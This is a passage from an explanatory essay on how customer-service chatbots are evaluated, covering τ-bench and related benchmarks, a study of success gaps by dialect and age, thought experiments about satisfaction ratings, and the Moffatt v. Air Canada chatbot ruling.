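In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35% of its airline tasks. Scores are much higher now. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapts the benchmark for Japanese and tests recent models on airline, retail and phone-support tasks. The table gives average success over three attempts, not pass^3.

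| Model | Airline | Retail | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (a small model) | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

While preparing these tests, Yano and colleagues found two flaws in the original. About 10% of the airline and retail tasks had no solution or no single correct one. In one task, the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent could only guess. The scoring software also treated empty replies as technical faults and excluded conversations where they persisted. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its English airline conversations with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When the empty replies were counted as failures, it scored 28.7%.

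High scores on retail tasks don't carry over to every kind of customer service. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a banking version in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents. Even leading models succeeded only about 25.5% of the time on a single attempt, and their reliability fell sharply over repeated attempts.

The customers in these tests are language models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to real people, with GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated customers were more polite than the real ones and asked more questions. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over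 in these two groups, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively, though the latter figure comes from only 22 people.

These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because GPT-4o is an old model and Seshadri and colleagues picked the tasks to cover a range of difficulty. The gap between groups matters more than how high the figures are. An operator that looks only at its average may think its chatbot works, when it works mainly for customers who write in a particular way.

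### For whom an exchange succeeds

Suppose the chatbot cancels Ana's lamp order, thanks her warmly and promises a refund without saying what it has cancelled. She gives it five stars. The exchange succeeded if it is measured by satisfaction, but a check of the database would show that it failed. Ana has lost a lamp she wanted and still has a noisy kettle, and the shop has lost a £60 sale. The manager who reports the ratings may be pleased at first, but not once the complaints come in.

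A correct refusal can leave the user dissatisfied. A man writes that he is Ana's husband and asks where the shop will deliver her lamp. The chatbot explains that it can give the address only to the account holder. He understands the explanation, but he replies rudely and gives the chatbot one star. The exchange succeeded for the shop, which has to protect its customers' details, and for Ana, who took no part in it. A satisfaction survey would count the low rating against the chatbot. τ-bench would pass the chatbot because the database is unchanged, but it would also pass one that gave him the address, for the same reason.

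τ-bench also takes the operator's policy as its standard of correctness. If a shop's policy were to reject valid returns, a chatbot that rejected Ana's would get full marks. Checking the final state can show that the system did what the operator wanted, but deciding whether the operator was entitled to want it requires a different standard, such as consumer law.

The false-claim exchange is also hard to score because the result depends on what the test-setter knows. If the policy is to refund anyone who reports a breakage, the correct final state includes a refund, and the chatbot passes. But if the test-setter has specified that the kettle is intact, the correct state might be no refund, and the chatbot fails for accepting a statement it had no reason to doubt. It seems fairer to judge the chatbot on what it could have found out. If the policy told it to ask for a photograph and it didn't,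 it handled the claim badly, and would have done so even with an honest customer.

The conversation needed no repair and left the customer satisfied, but it may harm others besides the shop. For example, the shop might bill a supplier for the supposed breakage, or honest customers might face stricter checks later.

### An answer that looked correct for months

A conversation can also seem successful to everyone until somebody acts on it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back for a total of $1,630.36 and applied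 within a week.

Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page that stated this policy. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund Moffatt wanted.

Nothing in the conversation would have revealed the problem. Moffatt asked a clear question, got a clear answer and understood it correctly, so there was nothing to repair. The airline sold two tickets. The chatbot had only given information, so comparing the database before and after would have shown no error. A test like τ-bench could have caught the mistake only if its designers had listed the rule about late applications among the facts a correct answer must contain.

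Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal therefore didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had understood the question or meant anything by its answer, and Air Canada had not explained what kind of system it was.

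The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know which part of a website to trust, and that Air Canada had not explained why they should check one part against another. Given Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the tribunal's view looks realistic as well as fair. If people check less when an assistant seems to have understood them, an operator can't count on them to find the assistant's mistakes.

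The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price of the flights and the bereavement fare. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The decision came in February 2024, 15 months after the chatbot's reply. A customer survey at the end of the conversation would have recorded it as a success, because nobody knew yet that it had failed.
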